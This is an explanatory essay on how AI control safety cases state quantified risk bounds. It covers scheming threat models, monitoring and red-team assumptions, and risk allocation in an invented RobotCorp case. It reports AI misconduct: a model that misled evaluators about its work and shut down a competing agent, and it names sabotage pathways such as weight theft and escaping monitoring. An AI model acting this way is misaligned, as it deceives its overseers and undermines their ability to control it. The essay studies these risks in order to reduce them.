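# Quantified top-level claims in AI control safety cases

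## What a safety case claims, and what a control argument adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The system's developer usually writes it, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether the system may run. Everything in the document supports a single statement, called the top-level claim.

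In an AI control safety case, a recent type of safety case, a developer argues that its safeguards would prevent an AI system from causing some unacceptable outcome, even if the system tried to. The outcome might be the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a financial loss above a stated size. Some developers state the top-level claim without figures, saying that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. Others include a number, for instance that the probability of the named outcome over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. The number makes the claim more exact but no easier to believe, and this causes much of the trouble with quantified claims.

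### A tree with one claim at the top

Engineers commonly build a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, and an argument as the rule that connects a claim to whatever supports it. It defines evidence as an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts people can trust.

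An invented safety case for the passenger lift in a town library has the top-level claim that the lift is safe enough for the public to use until the next annual inspection. Three sub-claims support it: the cabin will not fall, the doors will not close on anyone, and an engineer will reach a trapped passenger within an hour. The argument linking them to the top-level claim is that a survey of past accidents found no other way for a lift of this type to hurt somebody. The evidence is a load test for the cabin, a sensor log for the doors and a year of call-out records for the engineer. Drawn as a diagram, the case forms a tree, with the top-level claim at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches.

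A reviewer notices that every call-out in the records happened on a weekday, while the library also opens on Sundays. This is a defeater, a recorded doubt that would weaken or overturn a claim if it proved correct. The library can collect Sunday records, shut the lift on Sundays (which changes the setting the claim covers), or leave the doubt on file where the decision-maker will see it. Defeaters can also apply to the arguments. If the survey of accidents missed fires, all three sub-claims could be true and the top-level claim could still be false.

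Whoever wants to run the system has the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which reviewers assume the system is unsafe until they see a convincing argument that it is safe. The top-level claim also has to be about outcomes. For example, evidence that a library's lift meets a design standard, or that engineers tested it with the best available techniques, may be useful lower in the argument, but the library still has to explain why either fact means that nobody will get hurt.

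The top-level claim of Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer or operator did not intend. One step in the argument is that an AI would need the stealth of a top human to do such harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes that step by citing the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without any stealth. The outside reviewers also found no definition of "severe harm" and had to supply their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A vague term in the top-level claim is worse than one further down the argument, because without a definition nobody can tell what would make the claim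 false.

### From oil platforms to AI developers

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the nuclear industry was the first in Britain to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following design rules. Buhl and colleagues explain that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because the rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

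One of those accidents was the destruction of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, in July 1988, which killed 167 people. The regulations that followed the public inquiry made it unlawful, after November 1995, to operate an offshore installation in British waters unless the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had accepted a safety case for it. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) found evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, though other changes in the industry had also contributed. Some of the managers it surveyed doubted how reliable the estimates of loss of life were. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that little empirical research supports this view.

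Safety cases appeal to AI developers partly because they have no good rulebook to follow. As Lee and colleagues point out, developers train a large model and then discover what it can do, rather than writing it line by line to a specification. A safety case lets them use whatever methods suit the system, and its step-by-step reasoning helps outsiders find the weak spots. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since produced templates and a sketch of an AI control safety case, which Feakins and colleagues list among the work that builds on earlier AI proposals.

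The companies differ in how far they have committed to safety cases. In February 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would put a model with certain dangerous capabilities on general release only after a corporate governance body had approved a safety case for it. In September it extended such reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced machine-learning research abilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still requires a safety case for models that reach its critical capability levels. Anthropic used to require an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for AI research ability. Since February 2026 its policy has provided for Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all the models it has deployed. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July keeps those reports and provides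 for external review.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, think the AI field has adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In other industries, the case develops with the system, from the first design to decommissioning. AI developers mostly start theirs when the model is finished, to argue that it is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues object that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test planes did not crash. The criticism seems fair, although a developer who learns what a model can do only after training has less of a design record to show than an engine maker.

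### The robber and the diamond

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer can make into four types and explains them by analogy with the reasons a robber will not steal a diamond.

A developer can argue in four ways that an AI will not cause a harmful outcome. In an inability argument, the developer argues that the AI lacks the capabilities needed to cause the outcome in any setting where it could realistically end up. In a control argument, the developer argues that safeguards would prevent the outcome even if the AI tried to cause it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer argues that the AI would not cause the outcome even if it could. In a deference argument, the developer relies on another AI system's judgement that the AI is safe, and must first show that this judgement is at least as credible as that of human decision-makers.

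Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the types in roughly that order as models improve. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, judge that the first type, inability arguments, will probably no longer work for the most capable systems. They also doubt that Google DeepMind's case was purely an inability argument. It relied on assumptions about human oversight, so they read it as a control case. This matters to anyone who buys the model, because a control argument holds only in the setting where its safeguards operate, and the oversight does not come with the model.

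A control argument also makes a distinctive assumption about intent. Clymer and colleagues have the developer suppose that some of the AI systems, and some of the users, are pursuing the best strategy available to them for causing the unacceptable outcome. The assumption reflects the limits of testing. A lift cable can't change its behaviour because it is being tested, so a long run of passed load tests is decent evidence that it will hold the next day's load. A scheming AI might behave well for as long as it expected bad behaviour to fail, so good conduct in tests could come from a trustworthy system or from one waiting for an opportunity. Clymer and colleagues think that telling the two apart in advanced systems, conservatively enough for a safety case, will probably take fundamental research advances. A control argument avoids having to make this distinction by assuming that some systems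 are untrustworthy.

The probability that a system schemes and thereby causes the outcome equals the probability that it schemes multiplied by the probability that it causes the outcome given that it schemes. The first factor is at most 1, so if a developer can show that the second is below 1 in 10,000, the product is too, and nobody has to estimate how likely scheming is.

The second factor then becomes hard to establish, because people have to stand in for the AI. A red team, whose job is to look for ways the safeguards could fail, must be about as good at finding them as the AI would be. Clymer and colleagues think this is defensible for moderately capable systems, since the red team has inside knowledge of the safeguards and can try repeatedly. They are much less sure about systems whose work humans can no longer reliably check, which might come up with plans that no red team had considered.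 The worst-case assumption covers the AI's intentions, but its capability still has to be judged from evidence, and underestimating it would make the risk estimate too low.

### The number in the claim and the confidence in it

Suppose the library rewrites its top-level claim as "The probability that the lift injures someone before the next inspection is less than 1 in 10,000." That figure describes the risk from the lift, while confidence is how strongly one should believe the claim. An inspector might be almost certain that the claim is true, or might think it little better than a guess, and the figure would be the same. Risk and confidence are easy to mix up because people often express confidence as a probability too.

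Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a weather forecast to distinguish a claim from confidence in that claim. Suppose a forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow. If 1 in 20 such forecasts has been wrong in the past, and the forecaster has no reason to expect that rate to change, they can report 95% confidence in the forecast. The 95% describes the reliability of the forecasting rather than the weather itself. The same distinction applies when the forecast is itself a probability, such as a 10% chance of rain.

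In their notation, the belief that a deployed system will be safe is P_dss = f(P_c, P_conf), where P_c is the probability of safety stated in the claim and P_conf is the confidence in the argument for it. They don't specify the function, but made-up numbers show why both quantities matter. Suppose a decision-maker is 95% confident in a claim that the chance of harm is below 1 in 10,000, and thinks the chance would be 1 in 100 if the claim were wrong. The 5% of doubt alone contributes 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000. Adding the risk that remains if the claim is right brings the total to just under 6 in 10,000, nearly six times the number in the claim. Tightening the claim to 1 in a million at the same confidence would only reduce the total to about 5 in 10,000, while raising confidence in the original claim to 99% would reduce it to about 2 in 10,000.

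Barrett and colleagues describe two kinds of claim that developers can make about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. Developers can claim that the deployed system poses no cyber risk at all, but the argument for such a strong claim will probably earn less confidence. Or they can make a weaker, quantified claim, that the probability of harm above some number of dollars or deaths is no more than a stated percentage, and hope to support it better. Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method of building and checking safety cases developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. They repeat Bloomfield and Rushby's condition that a safety case arguing for a probability should include the number in the argument and justify it explicitly.

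Barrett and colleagues' 2026 paper on understanding works through a safety case for RobotCorp, an invented company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. The top-level claim is that the agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 probability of causing unacceptable harm over three months. One of the 18 defeaters they record against their own case is that this figure has no derivation and no confidence assessment. They say the case is still too immature for a confidence assessment, and they use it only to decide whether further work deserves funding. Google DeepMind's published safety case also lacks a stated level of confidence, and its outside reviewers recommend that developers provide one.

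Makers of cars and aircraft can use standards that set how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, so for now each developer decides how much confidence is enough.

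## The claim as a bounded probability over a fixed period

A developer could avoid some of this difficulty by claiming only that its system does not pose unacceptable risk, but a number makes the claim more useful. A reviewer can check a number, engineers can divide it among the parts of a system, an executive can weigh it against the benefits, and events can show it to be wrong, all of which are difficult or impossible when the claim says only that the risk is not "unacceptable".

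Two reviewers can agree that a lift poses no unacceptable risk when one has 1 in 100 in mind and the other 1 in a million, and they may never notice the difference. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961. Decision-makers had an assessment that the plan stood a "fair chance", but they understood the phrase differently, and the confusion contributed to the failure. If a claim includes a number, a reviewer can judge whether the evidence supports it. Twenty years without an injury is decent evidence that a lift's annual risk is below 1 in 10, but almost no evidence that it is below 1 in 10,000.

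Dividing the risk is even harder without figures. Suppose three teams each conclude that their part of a system poses no unacceptable risk. This doesn't show that the whole system is acceptable, because the three risks may add up to an unacceptable one. If each team shows that its part has less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of causing the outcome, the total is below 1 in 10,000. A team that can't meet its limit can ask another team to accept a lower one, and both will know how much lower it must be.

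Weighing the harm against the benefits also requires a probability. In their 2025 paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues describe a rational deployment decision as listing the possible actions, valuing their consequences, assigning each consequence a probability and choosing the action with the best expected result. Suppose a coding agent saves a company $2 million a quarter but might cause harm that would cost $50 million on average. If the chance of that harm is below 1 in 10,000 a quarter, the expected cost is under $5,000, far less than the savings. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected cost is $2.5 million, and the company would do better without the agent.

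The most useful property of a number may be that it can turn out to be wrong. When Barrett and colleagues wrote their 2026 safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker, they inherited an assumption from Google DeepMind's case that a company's oversight would work as well on an AI as on human employees. They withdrew it because it had no quantity attached and no measurement could support or refute it. "An argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case", they explain. They replaced it with a claim that RobotCorp's checks catch at least a stated share of deliberately planted faults. Tests could show that the checks fall short of that share, and therefore that this part of the argument has failed.

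The number in a top-level claim is harder to refute, since a 1 in 10,000 event could happen in any quarter, but one such event would still be strong evidence against it. The decision-maker from the previous section was 95% confident that the risk was 1 in 10,000 and thought it would otherwise be 1 in 100. If the harm occurred in the first quarter, Bayes' rule would cut that confidence to about 16%.

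### Arguing for the number inside the case

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that well-grounded numbers can sharpen judgement but carelessly used ones can suppress it. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers were seriously worried about how its O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on quantitative estimates that understated the risk.

One safeguard is to make the developer argue for the number in the safety case itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, distinguish internal from external probabilities. An internal probability is part of the top-level claim, and an accepted theory connects it to further probabilities in the sub-claims and evidence. Some nuclear safety cases, for instance, claim that a protection system has less than a certain chance of failing when it is needed in an emergency. With an external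 probability, the claim is unconditional ("the system is correct") and the only figure is the assessors' confidence in it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the internal approach whenever a case requires explicit quantification.

Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that a probability in the top-level claim directs attention to the particular system and what its engineers could change, whereas external calculations of confidence apply the same generic method to any argument. Suppose a library wants the yearly chance of a fatal fall in its lift to be below 1 in 10,000, but with one brake the chance is 1 in 500. Adding a second, equally reliable brake would reduce it to 1 in 250,000 if the two fail independently. An external confidence score might rise just as much if the library only wrote a better report.

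A safety case can use probabilities both inside its argument and in an external assessment of it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a developer might handle chance variation, such as how often brakes fail, inside the argument, and use the external assessment for doubts about the developer's own knowledge, such as whether the brake records are reliable. They also allow a single claim to combine both, as in "95% confidence that reliability is better than x".

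### The parts of the claim

Clymer and colleagues build a number into their definition of a safety case. The developer has to argue that the estimated probability of its AI systems causing a catastrophe during a deployment window is below an acceptable threshold, and they give 0.1% as an example. The general form of such a claim is:

P(outcome during the claim window | system, setting, assumptions) < p

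The vertical bar means "given". Everything to the right of it describes the circumstances in which the claim applies, and p is the bound. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a sketch of an AI control safety case that the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published in January 2025.

The system in the claim is what Clymer and colleagues call a "macrosystem", which includes the AI models, the ordinary software around them and the people who keep them safe. Their example is OpenAI's millions of copies of GPT-4 together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for restricting a deployment. A control argument depends mostly on the parts other than the models, so a company that dismissed its reviewers would be running a different system, and its old claim would no longer apply.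 The setting is whatever the system interacts with, such as users, online services and physical infrastructure.

The outcome has to be an event that people could recognise if it happened. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as devastation of a specified severity, for instance billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They count the AI as its cause only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the AI's direct involvement. A developer can also choose an earlier event, before anyone has been harmed. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) includes among its unacceptable outcomes an AI system gaining the ability to run code without monitoring during a high-stakes deployment. If a harm can happen only after the AI escapes monitoring, it can't be more probable than the escape, so an upper bound on the probability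 of escape also applies to the harm. Bounding the escape is a more demanding claim, though, because the AI might escape monitoring many times without hurting anyone.

A developer that claims a risk of "less than 1 in 1,000" is stating an upper bound, and the true risk could be far lower. An upper bound is easier to defend than a point estimate, but a reader who mistakes it for an estimate will think the system is more dangerous than the developer does.

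The claim covers a fixed period. Without one, the probability bound has no definite meaning, since almost any system will cause almost any outcome if it runs for long enough. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators reassess the case before extending the period, as they do when a certificate comes up for renewal in other industries. In a template from Lee and colleagues, the claim is that a system "meets defined safety thresholds" for deployment in a stated context. The template has no slot for a period, so a developer who uses it has to include the period in each threshold.

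The bound holds only if its assumptions do, and these are easy to overlook. A developer might assume that humans cannot steal the model's weights, or that customers who can retrain the model will obey the terms of service. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to justify such assumptions before discussing the AI's behaviour. Suppose the bound is 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that an assumption is false, and the developer can't rule out the outcome if it is. The lowest overall bound the developer can then claim is slightly more than 1 in 100.

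### RobotCorp's coding agent

Barrett and colleagues specify all these parts for RobotCorp, whose top-level claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm from its Gemini 2.5 coding agent is less than 1 in 10,000 over three months.

The decision originally covered general use of Gemini 2.5 at RobotCorp, and the team hoped to use Google DeepMind's safety case as a component. It found serious defeaters in that case that it could not resolve, so it narrowed the decision to a coding agent for the product development team. The system in the final claim therefore partly reflects what the team thought it could defend. This is a reasonable way to arrive at a claim, provided RobotCorp keeps to the narrower use.

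Barrett and colleagues define unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Read literally, this definition excludes an accident in which a robot maims a single worker. The financial limit is one hundredth of the $1 billion that outside reviewers supplied for "severe harm", which Google DeepMind had left undefined. Barrett and colleagues think many customers would find $1 billion far too high. They count harm over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code, which is hard to reconcile with the claim's three-month window. The claim is best read as bounding the probability that the agent does something during those three months that leads to unacceptable harm, then or later.

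The system, called the "instance", is defined as the capabilities of the deployed agent. Its configuration at any moment consists of the model version, the scaffold (the software that lets a model act as an agent) and the set of permissions. The claim covers every configuration used during the three months, but RobotCorp doesn't assume that an updated agent is as safe as its predecessor. After any change to the configuration, the agent can only propose code changes, and can't merge them into the company's products until RobotCorp has repeated its validation.

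This list omits the safeguards, so changing them would not trigger revalidation under the rule as written, even though the wider description of what RobotCorp's case covers includes them, along with the robots' own protective features. That looks like a mistake in a control argument, because weakening a safeguard could raise the risk as much as upgrading the model. The case also relies on things it provides no assurance about, including the base model as Google supplies it, the internet and RobotCorp's corporate functions.

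Barrett and colleagues then divide the 1 in 10,000 among the ways in which harm could arise.

| Source of harm | Bound over three months | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 1 in 10,000 | Top-level claim |
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate misuse safety case |
| No human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Divided into mistakes and scheming |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
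| Scheming | 1 in 40,000 | Divided by route to harm |
| Scheming, through product code | 1 in 40,000 | Argued in detail |
| Scheming, through RobotCorp's own systems | No number | Argued in outline |

Malice and mistakes together account for three-quarters of the risk threshold. Barrett and colleagues leave both to safety cases outside their project, and nearly all their detailed work concerns the remaining quarter.

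To justify adding the allocations, they adopt a rule that every harm scenario belongs to exactly one branch, and that a scenario with several causes goes to the branch of its dominant cause. The sum is a valid upper bound as long as each scenario appears in at least one branch, because counting a scenario twice only raises the total. But the sum may be too low if a scenario is left out of every branch. For example, an employee with a grudge might give the agent misleading instructions, and the agent might then make an honest mistake that causes most of the damage. The people writing the malice case and the people writing the mistakes case might each leave this scenario to the other group.

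Barrett and colleagues list as a defeater that they haven't tested their rule on such mixed scenarios, of which there may be many. When they compared their case with guidance on insider threats from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, they concluded that a risk could also come from an AI and a person working together, knowingly or not, or from an outsider manipulating either.

A more obvious problem is that the scheming allocation must cover two routes to harm, but the claim for one of them uses all of it. A scheming agent could hurt people through the code it writes for robots, or cause harm directly by acting on RobotCorp's own systems, such as its finance systems. The claim for product code, which rests on three layers of protection, is that the risk is below 1 in 40,000. That is the entire scheming allocation. The claim for the company's own systems contains no figure, only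 the statement that RobotCorp controls the risk "to an acceptable residual risk".

If this second route also received 1 in 40,000, the scheming total would be 1 in 20,000, and the total for all sources would rise to 1 in 8,000, which exceeds the bound in the top-level claim. RobotCorp could instead give each route 1 in 80,000, or divide the allocation unevenly, with 1 in 50,000 for product code and 1 in 200,000 for everything else. Either choice would make the product-code claim harder to support than the one Barrett and colleagues are working on now. Their entry for the split ends with the words "Allocations aren't set yet", and they describe the whole case as work in progress.

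Because the claims are quantified, simple subtraction shows that the scheming allocation has run out. The conflict would have been invisible if both claims had been only that the risk was acceptable. Lee and colleagues recommend that developers declare in advance how they will combine several thresholds and examine how the underlying risks are correlated. An advance declaration would also make it harder for a team to quietly move an allocation from one branch to another after seeing which claims its evidence could support.

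### What the safeguards have to achieve

RobotCorp's safeguards against scheming have to meet a bound of 1 in 40,000, four times tighter than the number in the top-level claim. Balesni and colleagues provide a formula for working out what this requires of a control argument. They write the probability that a scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome as the product of three factors:

P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme | AI can scheme) × P(AI causes unacceptable outcome | AI will scheme)

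Different arguments reduce different factors. An inability argument can show either that the AI can't scheme, because it lacks the necessary reasoning or awareness of its situation, or that it couldn't cause the outcome even if it did. Evidence about alignment, meaning how well the AI's goals match those its developer intended, bears on whether it will scheme.

A control argument bounds the last factor and sets the other two to 1, the worst-case assumption described in the previous section. This can be conservative. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that an AI can scheme, a 10% chance that it will if it can, and a 1 in 40,000 chance that it then causes the outcome. The product is 1 in 800,000, but the control argument gives a bound of 1 in 40,000, which is twenty times higher.

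RobotCorp assumes that its AI is misaligned, so its safety case includes no credit for good behaviour. This is consistent with Balesni and colleagues, who consider the science of alignment too young to be a core part of a safety case. If RobotCorp instead claimed that its agent had at most a 10% chance of scheming, the safeguards would need to hold the last factor only to 1 in 4,000, which would be much easier to test. But if the true chance of scheming were 50%, the risk would be 1 in 8,000, five times the scheming allocation.

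Even a perfect control argument of this kind would not address the mistakes branch. The formula covers an AI that pursues hidden goals, but an honest agent can still, by mistake, write code that makes a robot arm swing the wrong way. Some of the same safeguards may catch both kinds of fault, though a developer has to show that separately.

Balesni and colleagues use their formula to organise the reasoning and do not ask anyone to put numbers into it. They think that a safety case can do without a numerical estimate, and that current methods of producing one would very likely give miscalibrated results. The formula is still useful to someone who wants a number, because it shows which probabilities a control argument has estimated and which it has replaced with the worst case.

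### Converting between periods

Balesni and colleagues' formula also covers the AI's whole lifecycle, including training and testing before release, while RobotCorp's claim covers three months of use. Bounds over different periods have to be converted to the same period before they can be compared.

Suppose RobotCorp renews its claim every quarter with the same bound. If the chance of unacceptable harm is at most 1 in 10,000 in each quarter, the chance of getting through a year without any is at least 0.9999 multiplied by itself four times, or about 0.9996. The annual risk is therefore at most about 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. Over ten years it is about 1 in 250. For n periods with a bound of p each, the formula is:

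1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When the result is small, n times p is a good approximation. For larger risks it is too high. A 10% risk each quarter gives 40% a year by multiplication, but 34% by the exact formula. The exact formula assumes that the bound applies to each quarter given that no harm has happened so far. Multiplication gives an upper bound even if events in one quarter affect the risk in another.

Dividing an annual bound by four does not give a valid bound for a single quarter. A developer who has shown that the annual risk is below 1 in 2,500 can't claim that the risk for the coming quarter is below 1 in 10,000, because most of the year's risk might fall in that quarter, perhaps just after the developer introduces a new model.

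Clymer and colleagues use 0.1% as an example bound but don't fix the length of the deployment window. If the window is a year, the annual risk is at most 0.1%. If the developer keeps renewing a shorter window, the annual bound rises to about 0.4% for a quarter and about 5% for a week. A company could therefore make its number look more impressive by choosing a short window.

Other industries measure risk by use instead of by the calendar. The rule for commercial aircraft, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, is that catastrophic failures must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. That life comes to between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate can be no worse than about 1 in a billion per hour. If RobotCorp's agent ran day and night, a quarter would contain about 2,200 hours, and its bound would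 allow roughly 5 in 100 million per hour, nearly fifty times the aircraft figure. If it ran for only 500 hours, the same bound would allow about 2 in 10 million per hour. (A crashed airliner is also a much worse outcome than a $10 million loss, so the comparison shouldn't embarrass RobotCorp too much.)

A safety case can also bound the risk per output. The core claim of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is that a training method in which AI systems argue against each other can limit the proportion of a model's outputs that are misaligned, as long as the model does not deliberately underperform during training. To convert that proportion into a probability of harm, a developer has to know how many outputs the model will produce and how many misaligned ones it takes to cause the harm. With a limit of 1 in a million, an agent that produced 10 million outputs in a quarter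 could be expected to produce up to ten misaligned ones. That may not matter if the harm requires thousands, but Balesni and colleagues warn that a short sequence of actions might be enough for a catastrophe.

The amount of use matters for RobotCorp too. The company could double the amount of code its agent writes within the three-month window without changing the model, the scaffold or the permissions. Each extra piece of code is another opportunity for harm, yet the claimed risk would still be below 1 in 10,000. A claim over a calendar period should therefore include a limit on use among its conditions. Barrett and colleagues' definition of the instance does not include one.

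## The case for a claim without a number

A number in the top-level claim is useful only if it is roughly right, and Balesni and colleagues think current methods would very likely produce a miscalibrated one. A developer that agrees can state in plain words what its system won't do, or grade the risk as "low" or "very low", and put its effort into the supporting argument. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all worded their published claims in one of these ways.

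A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Weather forecasters can improve with practice because they find out every day whether it rained. Someone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe gets almost no such feedback. Suppose a developer claims every quarter for ten years that the risk of a catastrophe that quarter is below 1 in 10,000, when it is really 1 in 100. The chance that nothing goes wrong in those 40 quarters is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so the developer would probably have a spotless record even though the true risk was 100 times the claimed limit.

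Balesni and colleagues also found that each of the arguments they sketched about scheming needed numerous assumptions. Developers can't yet satisfy many of these with confidence, and it isn't settled how much evidence each one requires. An estimate of the overall risk would have to include the chance that each assumption is false, which is hard to estimate.

Leaving the number out doesn't improve the judgement behind it. A team that would have written "1 in 10,000" when the truth was 1 in 100 will write "very low" instead and be just as wrong. But leaving it out does change how people use the mistaken judgement. An executive who reads "1 in 10,000" can work out an expected cost and stop worrying, while one who reads "very low" can't do that calculation and may ask what the judgement is based on. The miscalibration objection is therefore strongest when a number will go straight into a calculation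 that nobody re-examines, and weaker when reviewers will examine how the number was reached.

### Anthropic's grades

In October 2025 Anthropic released a report on the risk that its models would sabotage the organisations using them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that substantially contribute to later catastrophic outcomes" was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains "very low but not negligible" as meaning that the models pose no "significant risk" of contributing "significantly" to such outcomes, but "significant" is also vague.

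Bowman (2025) wrote in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that Anthropic chose the weaker term "risk report" for the document because, in other fields, "safety case" suggests rigorous methods "grounded by decades of experience with frequency statistics". AI safety has no such experience yet, but Bowman would like the field to reach that standard eventually.

The team had planned to make three largely independent arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that Anthropic would catch an attempt in time. None of them was strong enough. Bowman said that without monitoring, current models could do "a lot of quite scary things". The alignment argument almost worked, but the team couldn't rule out rare cases in which something in a particular context makes a model depart from its normal behaviour. The control argument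 fell short because no frontier developer had all the infrastructure needed to make it compelling.

The team instead made a few dozen smaller claims and used them to argue that the risk was low on each of nine representative pathways to catastrophe, such as a model stealing its own weights or tampering with safety research. The work took about six months. The team spent most of the later months finding out who would notice if a model did something odd and how quickly they would respond, which meant talking to hundreds of people.

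This change of plan helps explain why there was no number. Three independent arguments, each with a 1 in 20 chance of failing, would all fail 1 time in 8,000. The chances of failure for a few dozen overlapping claims can't simply be multiplied in this way, because one weakness can undermine several of them. Bowman mentioned a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that turned out to matter in two or three of the pathways. The team found it by tracing each pathway in detail, and could recommend a fix without needing a probability.

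The grade has changed since the pilot. In February 2026 Anthropic again called the risk "very low but not negligible". In April Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) graded the risk for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for" earlier models. In August Anthropic raised the grade to "low". The Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026) attributed the change to Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in controlled tests, where it misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a competing AI agent. In September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeated that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low".

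A verbal grade can evidently respond to evidence, but the wording from April shows how coarse the scale is. Anthropic thought the risk had risen, though not enough to warrant the next grade, so it added a comparison. Readers can't tell from the wording whether the risk rose by 10% or tenfold.

### Multiplying words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its overall grade for misalignment with eight main claims, seven of which contain a word of degree. For instance, models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, explains how the claims fit together. Anthropic considers three types of naturally arising misalignment: types it has already observed, unknown types that affect a model's behaviour everywhere, and unknown types that appear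 only in certain contexts. The risk from each type is the product of three factors: broadly, whether the misalignment exists, how much harm it would do, and whether Anthropic would fail to mitigate that harm.

For unknown misalignment that affects a model everywhere, the post lists the first factor as "very low", the second as not mentioned and the third as "somewhat low". These words are hard to multiply. If "very low" means 1 in 100 and "somewhat low" means 1 in 3, the chance of an unmitigated case is 1 in 300. If they mean 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, it is 1 in 100,000. Both readings are natural, and they differ by a factor of more than 300 even before considering the size of the harm.

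The verbal grades do show where the argument is weakest. A control argument assumes that the AI is trying to cause the outcome, and the nearest equivalent in Anthropic's report is the claim about unknown pervasive misalignment. For that claim, Anthropic says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm. If that means 70%, they would fail three times in ten, whereas the fictional RobotCorp's safeguards have to keep the same kind of risk below 1 in 40,000. The low overall grade must therefore depend mainly on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist, which is also how the LessWrong post reads the report. The verbal grades alone are enough to show that this is not primarily a control case.

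Verbal grades can also hide disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models covered by the August report were low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's checks in that area include whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, which is at least partly measurable. The two organisations might also mean quite different things by "low".

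Someone also has to decide whether a verbal claim is good enough. Anthropic's current policy calls for a strong argument that risks are under control, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company both promises a good argument and decides what counts as one. The same objection would apply to a number that the company chose and assessed itself. Outside review helps in both cases, if the reviewers have enough access and independence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, although it made no redactions.

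### OpenAI's standard of sufficiency

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

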